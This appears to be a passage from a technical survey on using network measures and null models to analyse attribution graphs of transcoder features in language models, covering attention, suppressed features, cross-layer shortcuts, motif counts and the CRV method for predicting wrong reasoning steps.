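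Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, recover much of the missing information. For each token (the query), a head computes a score for every token it could attend to (the keys), then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The score depends on the residual stream at both positions, which sparse autoencoders can describe as a sum of features. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for each pair of features:

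score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ (vᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

Here aᵢ and vᵢ are the activation and vector of a feature at the query, aⱼ and vⱼ are those of a feature at the key, and W_QK is a fixed matrix for the head. If the activations are 2 and 3 and the part in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score.

The method also has to identify which heads carried each edge. In a transcoder graph, an edge between distant layers sums over every route through the heads in between. With 12 heads per layer, information can pass through any one of them or bypass them all, so five layers allow 13⁵ routes, or about 370,000. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. Each edge then splits into contributions from each head, the MLP block and the residual stream. But effects through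 MLP blocks are no longer linear. Paths also need a node at every layer, so degree and path length in these graphs can't be compared with those in transcoder graphs.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that carried "Sally" forward appeared to combine a search for any name with a search for the names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues tested this by removing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the calculation of attention to "Sally" in 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads. The model then predicted generic aunts' names instead of repeating "Sally". The original graph had no edges for these features' effect on attention, although the features clearly matter.

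This information is harder to turn into a node's degree. An ordinary edge joins two nodes, but an attention term involves two features and a head, and it affects everything the head carries between the two features' tokens. With 100 active features per token, each head has 10,000 terms for every pair of tokens. An analyst could add a node for each head at each pair of tokens and link the features to it, but that node could have 200 incoming connections and would look like a hub regardless of what the head did.

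The scores also leave out competition between tokens. If one token has a score of 3 and its only rival has 0, the first gets 95 per cent of the attention. If the rival's score is also 3, the first token's share falls to 50 per cent, even though the terms that make up its own score haven't changed. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms for rival tokens but have to find the important ones by hand.

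Attention heads can be important without appearing as nodes. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow, then whether it is red. The features at "banana" that fed into the model's judgement did not explain the different answers. One set of heads carried the edges when the colour was right, and another set did when it was wrong. Scaling the output of just one of these heads reversed the answer, and the same heads seemed to help check whether 18 + 5 = 23. A head that works across tasks like this is a good candidate for a hub. A component graph has a node for it, but an ordinary attribution graph includes its effect only in the weights of edges between features.

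Newer methods give attention its own nodes. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces attention layers with sparse units that are easier to interpret than whole heads. Neuronpedia can now draw graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that use these units as nodes and list the feature pairs that contribute to each unit's attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further so that many attention connections are exactly zero. This leaves fewer heads and token pairs to check for each edge, but the graph describes the retrained model, not the original.

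### Silent features

An attribution graph has nodes only for active features, so it cannot show one feature keeping another inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found an important case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for well-known people and things suppress "can't answer" features. Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives +4 from features for questions in general and −6 from features for Michael Jordan. Its pre-activation is −2, so it is inactive, and the graph omits it and both edges. In a question about the invented "Michael Batkin", the −6 is absent and the feature appears in the graph with an activation of 4.

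Negative edges in the graph come only from partial suppression. A feature that weakens 50 others gets 50 edges for doing so, but one that completely silences 50 others gets none. Ranking by out-degree could therefore put a weak suppressor above a strong one.

Researchers can add inactive features to a graph if they know which ones to add, but a transcoder may have tens of millions of features. Ameisen and colleagues narrowed the choice by comparing pairs of prompts, such as one about Jordan and one about Batkin, and examining features active in at least one of them. They also suggest removing active features one at a time to find which inactive features become active. A network analyst could count the features activated by each removal and report that count separately from the removed feature's ordinary degree.

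Combining data from many prompts can still leave out connections. Ameisen and colleagues tried weighting the connection between two features by how often they are active together, to remove connections that the model never uses. If one feature always suppresses the other, the two are never active together, so the connection gets a weight of zero.

### Cross-layer shortcuts

A cross-layer transcoder can combine several steps of a computation in one feature. This is useful when successive layers only amplify the same information, as in the chain of Copenhagen features, but misleading when a later layer computes something new from an earlier layer's result. In the per-layer graph for the same prompt, Ameisen and colleagues saw Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph did not show this exchange.

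*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that training encourages such omissions. The argument depends on the sparsity penalty, which in Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders is

tanh(c · ‖W_dec‖ · a)

for each feature, where a is the feature's activation, c is a constant, and ‖W_dec‖ is the length of all its decoder vectors joined end to end. Suppose the original model computes B from A in one layer and C from B in the next. A faithful transcoder needs one feature to write B and another to read B and write C. If both have an activation of 1 and a decoder length of 1, and c is 1, the total penalty is 2 × tanh(1), or 1.52. A single feature that reads A and writes both B and C has a decoder length of √2 and a penalty of tanh(√2), or 0.89. If the two versions reconstruct the model's outputs equally well, training favours the shortcut. The incentive is even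 stronger in transcoders that simply limit the number of active features, because extra decoder vectors then cost nothing.

The paper demonstrates the effect in a small network built by hand, so the true circuit is known. The network's first layer computes whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and its second layer computes whether both are true. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output using only first-layer features, in effect by memorising the 16 possible inputs. The resulting graph has two separate one-step routes from the inputs and does not show that the second layer used the first layer's results.

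The running example shows how this could remove a hub. F3 receives input from F1, F2 and R, and supplies 60 per cent of the output's input. Suppose that these three nodes wrote F3's contribution directly to the output instead:

| Node | Influence with F3 | Influence with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| F3 | 0.60 | no node |
| E1 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| F2 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| R | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| F1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
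| E2 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The most influential feature is gone, but no other node's influence has changed and the replacement score is still 0.68, so an analyst could not detect the omission from that score. Shortcuts are particularly damaging to claims about betweenness because they remove nodes in the middle of paths.

One objection is that a single step cannot compute everything that two steps can. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active when two numbers add up to 5. In a single step, its pre-activation would be a sum of contributions from the two numbers, so if it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A shortcut therefore needs separate features for different combinations of inputs. This is easy with 16 possible inputs but could be impractical for much of what a language model does.

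Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from a larger model in *Cross-Layer TopK*. They trained a cross-layer transcoder for Qwen3-8B with exactly 360 active features per token, which it could distribute freely over the model's 36 layers. An even split would give each layer ten. Most of layers 10 to 22 received 12 to 14, and layers that were harder to reconstruct generally received more. One would not expect this if nearly all computation had collapsed into the first few layers. However, layer 3 received 13.8 features despite being easy to reconstruct, and the last layer received only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues attribute both results to how easily early features can write to later layers. The same prediction follows from the shortcut argument, but these counts cannot show whether any particular feature skips a real step.

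Per-layer transcoders avoid this kind of shortcut, but they can also learn mechanisms that the model does not use. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders to imitate a layer that outputs the absolute value of each input number. They normally learned the correct method. When one particular input made up 5 per cent of the training data, a transcoder also learned a feature that recognised this input and produced the whole answer, which the original layer does not do. Olah argues that matching the model after every layer limits how far a transcoder can diverge from it. That limit is weaker for cross-layer transcoders, since the one trained on the hand-built network matched both layers and still skipped a step.

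Olah removed the memorised feature by also training the transcoder to match how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input. He presents this as a possible direction and expects an exact match to be undesirable in real models.

Cross-layer transcoders have an incentive to take shortcuts, but nobody has measured how often this produces a wrong circuit in a large model. Lindsey and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 generally had better replacement scores than per-layer ones, even with similar numbers of parameters, but a shortcut would not lower that score. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the original and replacement models in the same way, the two types of transcoder predicted the direction of the resulting changes about equally well. The safest approach is to make both graphs for the same prompt. If a feature is a hub only in the cross-layer graph,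 an analyst should check whether the per-layer graph has a chain of similar features in its place or a series of different ones. Different features suggest that the cross-layer hub has absorbed other steps.

### Split features

A transcoder often divides one concept among several features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and features became less general as the transcoder got larger. A better reconstruction can therefore make a hub harder to see. Splitting also makes it harder to match nodes across prompts.

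The effect of splitting depends on how the connections divide. If a concept that feeds 12 later features splits into three features that feed four each, each part has an out-degree of 4 and the hub disappears. In the "DAG" example, three features responded to the word "Digital" and all fed the same later nodes. If there were 12 such nodes, each "Digital" feature would keep an out-degree of 12, and each later node would receive three connections instead of one. The 15 nodes would form a 3-core, whereas a single "Digital" feature would produce a star with no 2-core. An analyst could therefore mistake a redundant description of one concept for a densely connected core.

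A related problem, called feature absorption, occurs when a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, a general feature for US cities might respond to every city except New York and Los Angeles, so graphs for prompts about those two would omit its connections.

Lindsey and colleagues describe another kind of fragmentation. Other researchers have found that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs for the same task show many "lookup table" features for particular combinations of digits, and no single node corresponds to the helix.

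Ameisen and colleagues deal with split features by grouping them into supernodes. They choose the groups by judgement, using features that play a similar role on the prompt, and calculate the edge from supernode S to supernode T as follows:

edge = Σₜ e(t) · A(t, S) / Σₜ e(t)

The sums run over each feature t in T. A(t, S) is the share of t's input that comes from features in S, and e(t) is the share that comes from outside T. The edge is therefore a weighted average in which features that get most of their input from within T count for less.

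Suppose F1 and F3 in the running example are grouped into a supernode because they represent the same concept. All of F1's input comes from outside the group, so its weight is 1, while half of F3's comes from F1, so its weight is 0.5. The edge from E1 to the supernode is (1 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0) / 1.5, or 0.67. The same rule gives 0.10 from F2, 0.07 from R, and 0.17 from the supernode to itself. In the grouped graph, E1's influence on the output rises from 0.49 to 0.62, because the rule averages the inputs of F1 and F3 although only F3 has an edge to the output. The supernode's edge to itself also means the graph no longer runs strictly forward. Grouping makes a graph easier to read, but influence is more reliable when calculated before grouping.

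Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, replace the manual judgement with fixed rules. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", they use a language model to write a few related prompts and record where each feature is most active. A feature that peaks on "Texas" across these prompts joins a "Texas" group. Another feature peaked on "is" in the original prompt, but in the other prompts it peaked on various small words just before "capital", so it joins a "say capital" group. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

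The rules placed 458 of the graph's 1,182 features in eight supernodes, whereas a human had placed 21 features in five. Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by suppressing the features for another state's prompt and amplifying the Dallas features, to see whether the model would answer "Austin":

| Dallas features amplified | Successful swaps, out of 49 states |
|---|---|
| Automated supernodes | 40 |
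| Human supernodes | 38 |
| Most influential features, ungrouped | 6 |
| Random features | 0 |

The automated groups did about as well as the human ones, although the features to suppress came from the automated method in both cases. Swaps worked less often in some other domains, with success rates of 42 per cent for company founders and 19 per cent for painters' first names. Birardi and Paulo did not test how much the groups depend on the thresholds in their rules.

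The most influential features may still be important despite their poor result. A feature for capital cities in general would be active for every state, so amplifying it would not favour Austin. Swaps are therefore a good test of features for a specific concept, but not of general-purpose hubs. A graph of eight supernodes is also too small for most network measures, since it has only 28 pairs of nodes.

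### What an ablation can check

Researchers can test a graph by ablating a feature, which means switching it off in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues did this in the test that gave the rank correlation of 0.72, switching off each feature over a range of three layers, starting with its own. Few features with low influence in the graph had large effects. This is encouraging, because a large effect from a low-influence feature would be a sign of missing edges. But the test held attention patterns fixed, so it could not have revealed a feature whose main role is to direct attention. A search for missing hubs has to let attention change and include features that the graph ranks low.

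The local replacement model also matches the original model less closely in layers further from a disturbance. One layer after the disturbance, changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Over later layers, the changes became gradually less accurate in direction and far less accurate in size. Larger transcoders did slightly worse. A graph is therefore better evidence of a feature's effect on the next few layers than of an early feature's effect on the whole model.

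An ablation can check some claims about hubs much better than others:

| Claim about a node | Suitable test | Strength of the test |
|---|---|---|
| It matters to the output | Switch it off and measure the change in the prediction | Good |
| It affects many later features | Switch it off, let attention change, and count the features that respond | Good, but the count includes indirect effects |
| It links two groups of features | Change the first group while holding the node at its original value, and see whether the second group still changes | Good for that route only |
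| It belongs to a k-core | Test each connection separately | A single ablation is not enough |

These tests need careful controls. In three of Birardi and Paulo's four domains, amplifying and suppressing random features reduced the original answer more than doing the same to the labelled features, though the random features rarely produced the intended new answer. Damage to the output is therefore weak evidence that a node is a hub. A fairer test is whether the candidate affects more later features than other features from the same layers with similar activations do.

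A small effect is also inconclusive, because other parts of the model may compensate. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues needed fewer than half as many heads to change the answer when they froze the attention patterns of all the others. They suspect that later heads normally take over when an earlier one stops attending. A hub with a backup could therefore appear unimportant when researchers remove it alone, so the test is worth repeating with likely backups frozen.

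## Which measures and null models suit a graph that only runs forward?

An ablation can test a candidate hub, but researchers usually need a network measure to find the candidate first. Most standard measures come from the study of graphs whose paths can return to their starting point, such as networks of friendships or web links. In a graph that only runs forward, a node's position affects its score on many of these measures, regardless of what the node does.

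These are the scores for the running example before pruning:

| Node | In-degree | Out-degree | Out-strength | Betweenness | Paths to Y | Influence on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 | 0.49 |
| E2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0.19 |
| R | 0 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 2 | 0.32 |
| F1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.30 |
| F2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 0.38 |
| F3 | 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 4 | 0.60 |
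| Y | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | – |

A node's out-strength is the sum of the input shares it supplies. "Paths to Y" counts the routes from E1, E2 or R to Y that pass through the node. E1 ranks first on out-strength, F2 on betweenness and F3 on influence.

### Degree and position

Later nodes can have more inputs simply because more nodes come before them. Suppose a model has 20 layers, with five active features per layer at each of ten tokens. A feature in layer 3 at the second token can receive edges from only 20 features, while one in layer 15 at the last token can receive them from 700. The first feature can send edges to 765 features, and the second to only 25.

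The same thing happens in a random graph. In *Random graph models for directed acyclic networks*, Karrer and Newman (2009) discuss a model in which every pair of nodes is equally likely to be connected, always in the forward direction. If the average node has ten inputs, a node one-tenth of the way through the order has about two inputs and 18 outputs, and a node nine-tenths of the way through has about 18 inputs and two outputs. A list of the nodes with the highest in-degree will tend to contain late features even if the model has no hubs. Dividing each node's degree by the number of connections it could have had removes most of this effect.

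In-degree also depends on the pruning threshold. The effective number of inputs is a weighted alternative that avoids this problem because an analyst can compute it on the full graph. It equals 1 divided by the sum of the squared input shares. F3's shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which gives 1 / (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or about 2.6. A feature with a thousand inputs, two of which supply nearly everything in equal amounts, has an effective number close to 2.

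### Betweenness, PageRank and influence

Betweenness favours nodes in the middle of the forward order, because a node can lie between two others only if one comes before it and the other after it. In an order of 101 nodes, the middle node could lie between 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs, while a node with ten others before it could lie between only 10 × 90 = 900.

Betweenness also counts only the shortest paths. The shortest paths from E1 and E2 to Y bypass F3, so F3 scores far below F2 even though it supplies 60 per cent of Y's input. Sabrin and Dovrolis (2016), in *The Hourglass Effect in Hierarchical Dependency Networks*, recommend counting every path from a source (a node with no inputs) to a target (a node with no outputs). A node's path centrality is the number of these paths that run through it. This is easy to calculate in a forward-only graph, by multiplying the number of paths from sources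 to the node by the number from the node to targets. For F2, this is 2 × 2 = 4.

Path counts are less biased towards the middle. If five nodes have every possible forward connection, there are eight paths from the first node to the last, and each of the three nodes in between lies on four of them. All three have a betweenness of zero, because the shortest path between any two nodes is a direct edge.

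Sabrin and Dovrolis also consider PageRank and eigenvector centrality unsuitable for acyclic graphs. PageRank's random walker drifts towards the outputs, and reversing the arrows makes it drift towards the tokens instead. Eigenvector centrality gives every node a score of zero. It scores each node in proportion to the summed scores of the nodes that point to it, so a source, which has no incoming edges, scores zero. Nodes that receive input only from sources then score zero as well, and so on through the whole graph.

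Influence avoids these problems. A node's influence on Y is the probability that a random walk backwards from Y visits it, where each step goes to an input with probability equal to that input's share. Influence is also a weighted version of path centrality. The shares of a node's inputs add up to 1, so the paths that reach it from tokens and errors have a total strength of 1, and the total strength of all paths through it to Y equals its influence. An analyst who wants a PageRank or a path count for an attribution graph can therefore use the influence scores that the pruning algorithm has already computed.

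### Signs and shares

Normalising the inputs makes in-strength useless, because it is 1 for every node that has any inputs. A feature with inputs of +50 and −49 then has the same in-strength as a feature with a single input of +1. Their pre-activations are also the same, but the first feature's depends on two large inputs nearly cancelling. The raw in-strengths, 99 and 1, distinguish them.

Out-strength still varies after normalisation, but it is biased towards early nodes. E1 is F1's only source, so it supplies all of F1's input. That share makes up two-thirds of E1's out-strength, even though F1 has less influence than any other feature. Weighting each share by its target's influence corrects for this, and the weighted sum equals the source's own influence.

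Influence ignores signs, however, so it cannot distinguish a node that promotes the output from one whose effects cancel. Suppose the edge from F2 to F3 were inhibitory. F2 would promote Y directly with a strength of 0.20 and suppress it through F3 with a strength of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Its influence would still be 0.38, although its net effect would be only 0.02.

One solution is to add up the positive and negative paths separately. A path is negative if it has an odd number of inhibitory edges, so a feature that suppresses a suppressor counts as a promoter. F2's scores would then be +0.20 and −0.18, which show that F2 is heavily involved but has a small net effect.

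### Directed cores

Giatsidis, Thilikos and Vazirgiannis (2012) extend the k-core to directed graphs in *D-cores*. Their (k, l)-D-core is the largest subgraph in which every node has at least k outgoing and l incoming edges, counting only edges within the subgraph. Repeatedly deleting any node that falls short on either count leaves this subgraph. Giatsidis and colleagues tested the method on Wikipedia, where two pages can link to each other, and on citation networks.

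Attribution graphs have no D-cores. Goñi, Corominas-Murtra and colleagues (2010) point out in *Exploring the randomness of Directed Acyclic Networks* that an acyclic graph always has at least one node with no outgoing edges and one with no incoming edges. Deleting nodes cannot create a cycle, so the same holds for whatever remains. If every node must have an outgoing edge, the procedure deletes Y first, then F3, and continues back to the tokens until nothing is left. Requiring an incoming edge instead empties the graph from the tokens forward. *An O(m) Algorithm for Cores Decomposition of Networks* allows cores based on in-degree, out-degree or their sum, but only the sum can give a non-empty core in a forward-only graph.

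Using the sum symmetrises the graph, treating every arrow as a two-way link. The resulting core may have little in common with the cores that brain researchers describe. If three token embeddings all feed the same three features, the six nodes form a 3-core, but no directed path connects one embedding to another and no path is longer than one edge. An undirected k-core can show that a group is densely connected, but not that its members exchange or integrate information.

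Sabrin and Dovrolis define a core that does use direction. It is the smallest set of nodes that together lie on a chosen fraction of all source-to-target paths, usually 80 to 95 per cent. Finding the exact set is computationally hard, so they use an approximation:

1. Find the node with the highest path centrality and add it to the core.
2. Remove that node from the graph and recount the paths.
3. Repeat until the core covers the chosen fraction.

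This avoids filling the core with nodes that all lie on the same paths. In OpenSSH, a program for secure remote logins, three of 1,300 functions covered 80 per cent of paths. In a network of US Supreme Court cases related to abortion, four of 1,502 cases covered 95 per cent. Sabrin and Dovrolis had first removed OpenSSH's logging and error-handling functions, which have high path centrality mostly because so many other functions call them. Features for punctuation or common words might also need to be removed from a language model's graph.

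For attribution graphs, the method also needs to restrict the core to features. Every path in the running example ends at Y, so the method would otherwise return Y alone. With this restriction, F2 and F3 together cover six of the seven paths, all but R→Y. If only paths that start at a token count, F2 is sufficient on its own because it covers four of five, so the treatment of error nodes again changes the core.

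Sabrin and Dovrolis measure how unusual a core is by comparing it with the core of a flattened graph, which replaces each path with a direct edge from its source to its target. Their score is 1 − C / C_f, where C is the size of the real core and C_f is the size of the flattened graph's core. With a single output, both sizes are 1, so the score is zero. The comparison is therefore informative only when the graph has several outputs or when an analyst combines prompts with different outputs.

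### Random graphs that keep the order

To interpret a high score, an analyst needs to know what score to expect by chance. A null model provides this baseline by randomising the graph while preserving some of its properties. The usual method, called switching, picks two edges, such as A→B and C→D, and replaces them with A→D and C→B. Repeating this many times randomises the connections but keeps every node's in-degree and out-degree.

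Switching can create edges that run backwards. Carstens (2013), in *Motifs in Directed Acyclic Networks*, studied how this affects the search for motifs, small patterns that are more common in a real network than in randomised ones. With switching as the null model, she sometimes found "anti-motifs", patterns rarer than expected, that contained cycles. They were rarer only because the randomised graphs could contain cycles and the real ones could not.

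Karrer and Newman argue that the order of the nodes is the basic property of these networks, and that the lack of cycles merely follows from it. Their null model therefore preserves the order as well as the degrees. In terms of a transformer, it works as follows:

1. Cut every edge in half, so that each node keeps its original number of outgoing and incoming ends.
2. Go through the nodes in order. Join each incoming end to a randomly chosen, unused outgoing end of an earlier node.

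An edge in an attribution graph has to lead to a later layer and cannot lead to an earlier token. A suitable null model rejects any new edge that breaks these rules. It should also preserve node types, as *People, Places & Things* (2026) does for networks of research programmes, so that error nodes exchange edges only with other error nodes.

The conclusion can depend on which properties of the graph the null model preserves. Goñi and colleagues tested four null models on three acyclic networks, including the cell lineage of a worm. The real networks generally looked more ordered than chance when the null models preserved only each node's total number of connections, but were close to random when the models also preserved how many of those connections were inputs and how many were outputs.

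The running example shows how much the degrees and the order can explain. A feedforward loop is a set of three nodes in which A feeds B, B feeds C, and A also feeds C directly. The example has two, F2→F3→Y and R→F3→Y, each with a direct edge from the first node to Y. If the nodes come in the order E1, E2, R, F1, F2, F3, Y, exactly 29 graphs have the same order and degrees and no duplicate edges. Twenty of them have two feedforward loops and nine have three. The mean is 2.31 and the standard deviation is 0.46, so

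Z = (observed − mean) / standard deviation = (2 − 2.31) / 0.46 ≈ −0.67

The loops are slightly less common than expected, although someone looking at the drawing might take them for a design principle.

Karrer and Newman's method can join the same two nodes more than once. This hardly matters in a large, sparse graph, but pruned attribution graphs are often dense. At a density of 0.37, about one edge in six would duplicate another even if the edges were spread evenly. Merging the duplicates would leave the randomised graphs with fewer edges than the real one, and so fewer loops. *People, Places & Things* warns of a similar problem, in which deleting edges from randomised graphs to remove cycles can inflate the Z-scores. Carstens offers null models that preserve the order and the degrees without creating duplicates.

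### Feedforward loops in 99 attribution graphs

The largest motif study of attribution graphs comes from Michael J. Kenney, whose tool circuit-motifs appears among the community projects in Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. The results come from a forum post, not that announcement, and the forum's automated filter rejected the post under a rule against text written with heavy help from language models. The numbers could still be right, but nobody appears to have reviewed them, so they need checking.

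Kenney took 99 graphs from Neuronpedia, with between 24 and 433 nodes, and counted each of the 16 possible patterns of connection among three nodes. He compared each graph with 1,000 rewired versions, which he describes as preserving the in-degrees, the out-degrees and the forward direction. These are the main results:

| Pattern | Result | Mean Z |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward loop | More common than expected in all 99 graphs | +25.7 |
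| Chain, A→B→C with no direct edge from A to C | More common in 97% of graphs | +19.8 |
| Five patterns containing a two-way connection | Less common in 99–100% of graphs | −15 to −17 |
| Cycle of three nodes | Less common in 98% of graphs | – |

(The post describes the chain partly as A sending to both B and C, but in the standard coding, which igraph documents, it is the directed line A→B→C.)

A transformer cannot produce a cycle or a two-way connection within a single pass, so the absence of both in the last two rows is expected. The rows also show a problem with the null model. If the rewired graphs had run only forward, they would have had none of these patterns either, so the mean and standard deviation would both have been zero and the Z-score undefined. A score of −15 is possible only if the rewired graphs contained many of them.

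The first two rows lead to the same conclusion. The number of two-edge paths through a node is its in-degree multiplied by its out-degree. In a forward-only graph, each of these paths is either a chain or part of exactly one feedforward loop. The running example has two loops and six chains, for a total of eight paths, and all 29 randomised versions also total eight. If a null model preserves both the degrees and the order, any excess of loops must therefore come with an equal shortage of chains. Kenney found an excess of both, which is impossible under the null model he describes.

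The mean of 25.7 is probably too high as a result. A triangle of connections in a forward-only graph is always a feedforward loop. If the three directions are random, two of the eight possible arrangements are cycles, so a null model that ignores the order has about a quarter fewer feedforward loops. The excess may still be real, because Carstens found the same motifs in three real acyclic networks whether or not the null model preserved the order. But someone would have to confirm it by repeating the analysis with a null model that preserves the order.

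Kenney found that the Z-score for feedforward loops had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the number of edges, so a large score may only indicate a large graph. He corrected for this by dividing each graph's 16 scores by the length of the vector they form, which reduced the correlation to −0.02. The resulting profile shows which patterns are relatively common, but no longer shows how strong the excess is.

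He then compared profiles by cosine similarity. The similarities were 0.84 to 0.99 for one graph pruned at different thresholds, and 0.86 to 0.91 for three different models on the same prompt. A large change of threshold can thus alter the profile about as much as switching models. The high similarities are also weak evidence of a universal structure, because every forward-only graph lacks patterns with cycles and so will get many of the same negative scores when compared with a null model that allows them.

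An excess of feedforward loops in the whole graph may come from only a few nodes. *Node-Specific Triad Pattern Mining for Complex-Network Analysis* (2014) examined two gene-regulation networks in which the feedforward loop was a motif, and found that a few nodes accounted for most of the excess. In Kenney's graph for the Dallas prompt, one "say a capital" feature was the target of five loops. Counting loops per node would be more useful for finding hubs than counting them across the whole graph. The counts should also separate loops by sign, because the direct edge in one of the Dallas loops was inhibitory and opposed the indirect route.

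### Pruning inside the null model

Even with a correct forward-only null model, an analyst might attribute structure created by pruning to the language model. Pruning the running example at a node threshold of 0.8 removes four of the six chains but neither of the feedforward loops. The share of two-edge paths that belong to a loop rises from 25 to 50 per cent, although the language model has not changed. In this small example, the pruned graph's degrees fully explain the two loops. In a larger graph, pruning could also favour feedforward loops beyond what the degrees explain, because it keeps edges between influential nodes, which often feed one another.

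Rewiring the pruned graph cannot correct for this, because the randomisation comes after the selection. A better null model would start with the full graph. That graph has nearly all the possible edges, so the analyst would shuffle the weights instead of the connections. The analyst could exchange each target's incoming weights among sources of the same type, layer and token position, then recompute influence, prune with the original settings and count the loops. If the real graph had more loops than the shuffled versions, the excess would be better evidence about the model.

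The result would apply to only one pruning method. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) keeps enough edges to account for 95 per cent of their total effect on the output, rather than the usual 98. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* removes edges whose absolute weight is below a fixed cut-off, regardless of their effect on the output. That rule should create less clustering around influential nodes, but it favours features with large activations, so it needs its own null model.

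## What have network measures of these graphs found so far?

Researchers have used network measures of these graphs to predict whether an output is wrong and to make claims about the model itself, for instance that a few hubs carry much of its information. These uses need different evidence, because a statistic can predict errors for reasons that have little to do with how the model's parts are connected. If longer prompts produce larger graphs and also cause more mistakes, the number of nodes will predict mistakes, which may be useful, but the prompt's word count would predict them too.

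### Predicting wrong reasoning steps

Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), the method in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, uses graph statistics to detect mistakes in step-by-step reasoning. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct three types of problem: Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions, and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They made an attribution graph at the last token of each step, traced at most 4,096 features, and pruned the graph to about 80 per cent of influence. A classifier then received three families of statistics:

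- **Global:** the number of nodes, the probability of the most likely next token, and the entropy of the prediction (how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens).
- **Node:** influence scores, feature activations, and the number of active features in each layer.
- **Topological:** the number and weights of edges, density, degree, betweenness, connected components and path lengths.

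For the Boolean and arithmetic problems, the researchers kept only the steps on which an automatic check and a larger language model agreed about correctness. The language model alone judged the GSM8K steps. These are the results:

| Problems | Steps | Wrong steps | AUROC, best baseline | AUROC, CRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 126,624 | 0.2% | 58.81 | 75.87 |
| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2% | 76.45 | 92.47 |
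| GSM8K | 8,737 | 6.6% | 62.55 | 70.17 |

AUROC measures how often, as a percentage, the classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong step a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one, so random guessing would score 50. The baselines used the model's output scores or its internal activations.

Despite its high AUROC, the classifier raises too many false alarms to be a practical error detector when mistakes are rare. To catch 95 per cent of the wrong arithmetic steps, it also flagged 37 per cent of the correct ones. In 10,000 steps, it would flag 114 wrong steps and about 3,660 correct ones. The paper presents CRV as a scientific instrument and says it takes too much computation for everyday use.

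### Graph structure, length or confidence?

On arithmetic, removing the topological statistics lowered the AUROC by only 1.6 points, compared with 2.9 for the global statistics and 4.2 for the node statistics. The three groups overlap, so these drops don't measure how well each group would work alone. For example, a classifier that loses the node counts still has the number of edges. But CRV did almost as well without any measure of degree, betweenness or path length, so its success is weak evidence that errors have a distinctive network structure.

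Output confidence probably does not explain the result either. On arithmetic, the probability of the top token scored only 62 by itself, and entropy scored 60.

Text length is harder to rule out. CRV's transcoders keep at most 128 features per layer at each token, which over 32 layers allows 4,096 active features per token. The total number of active features, one of the classifier's inputs, is therefore roughly proportional to the number of tokens. Length also affects the other statistics, because the cap on traced features removes more from longer texts. In a 200-token text, the cap would keep one active feature in 200.

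The model was also less accurate on longer arithmetic expressions: 95 per cent of its final answers were right with three operators and 53 per cent with ten. CRV still beat the baselines when expressions with five, seven and ten operators were tested separately, so expression length cannot fully explain its results. A step's position in the solution could still matter, so a classifier trained only on length, position and output confidence would be a useful additional baseline.

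The timing of the graphs also makes them hard to interpret. A graph made at the last token of a step explains the model's prediction of what comes next, so it does not directly trace the calculation that produced the mistake. Graphs made at the last token before each step, when the mistake did not yet exist, still gave an AUROC of 86.0 on arithmetic. On GSM8K they gave 70.3, about the same as the later graphs. Much of the signal therefore precedes the error and could reflect the problem's difficulty or the model's plan for the next step.

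Finally, classifiers trained on one type of problem did poorly on the others:

| Trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| Arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| GSM8K | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| All three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |

Scores below 50 mean that the classifier tended to give correct steps a higher estimated chance of error than wrong ones. If wrong reasoning generally produced fragmented graphs or graphs without hubs, a classifier trained on one type of problem should have been able to detect errors in another. The paper concludes that the signatures of error are specific to each domain.

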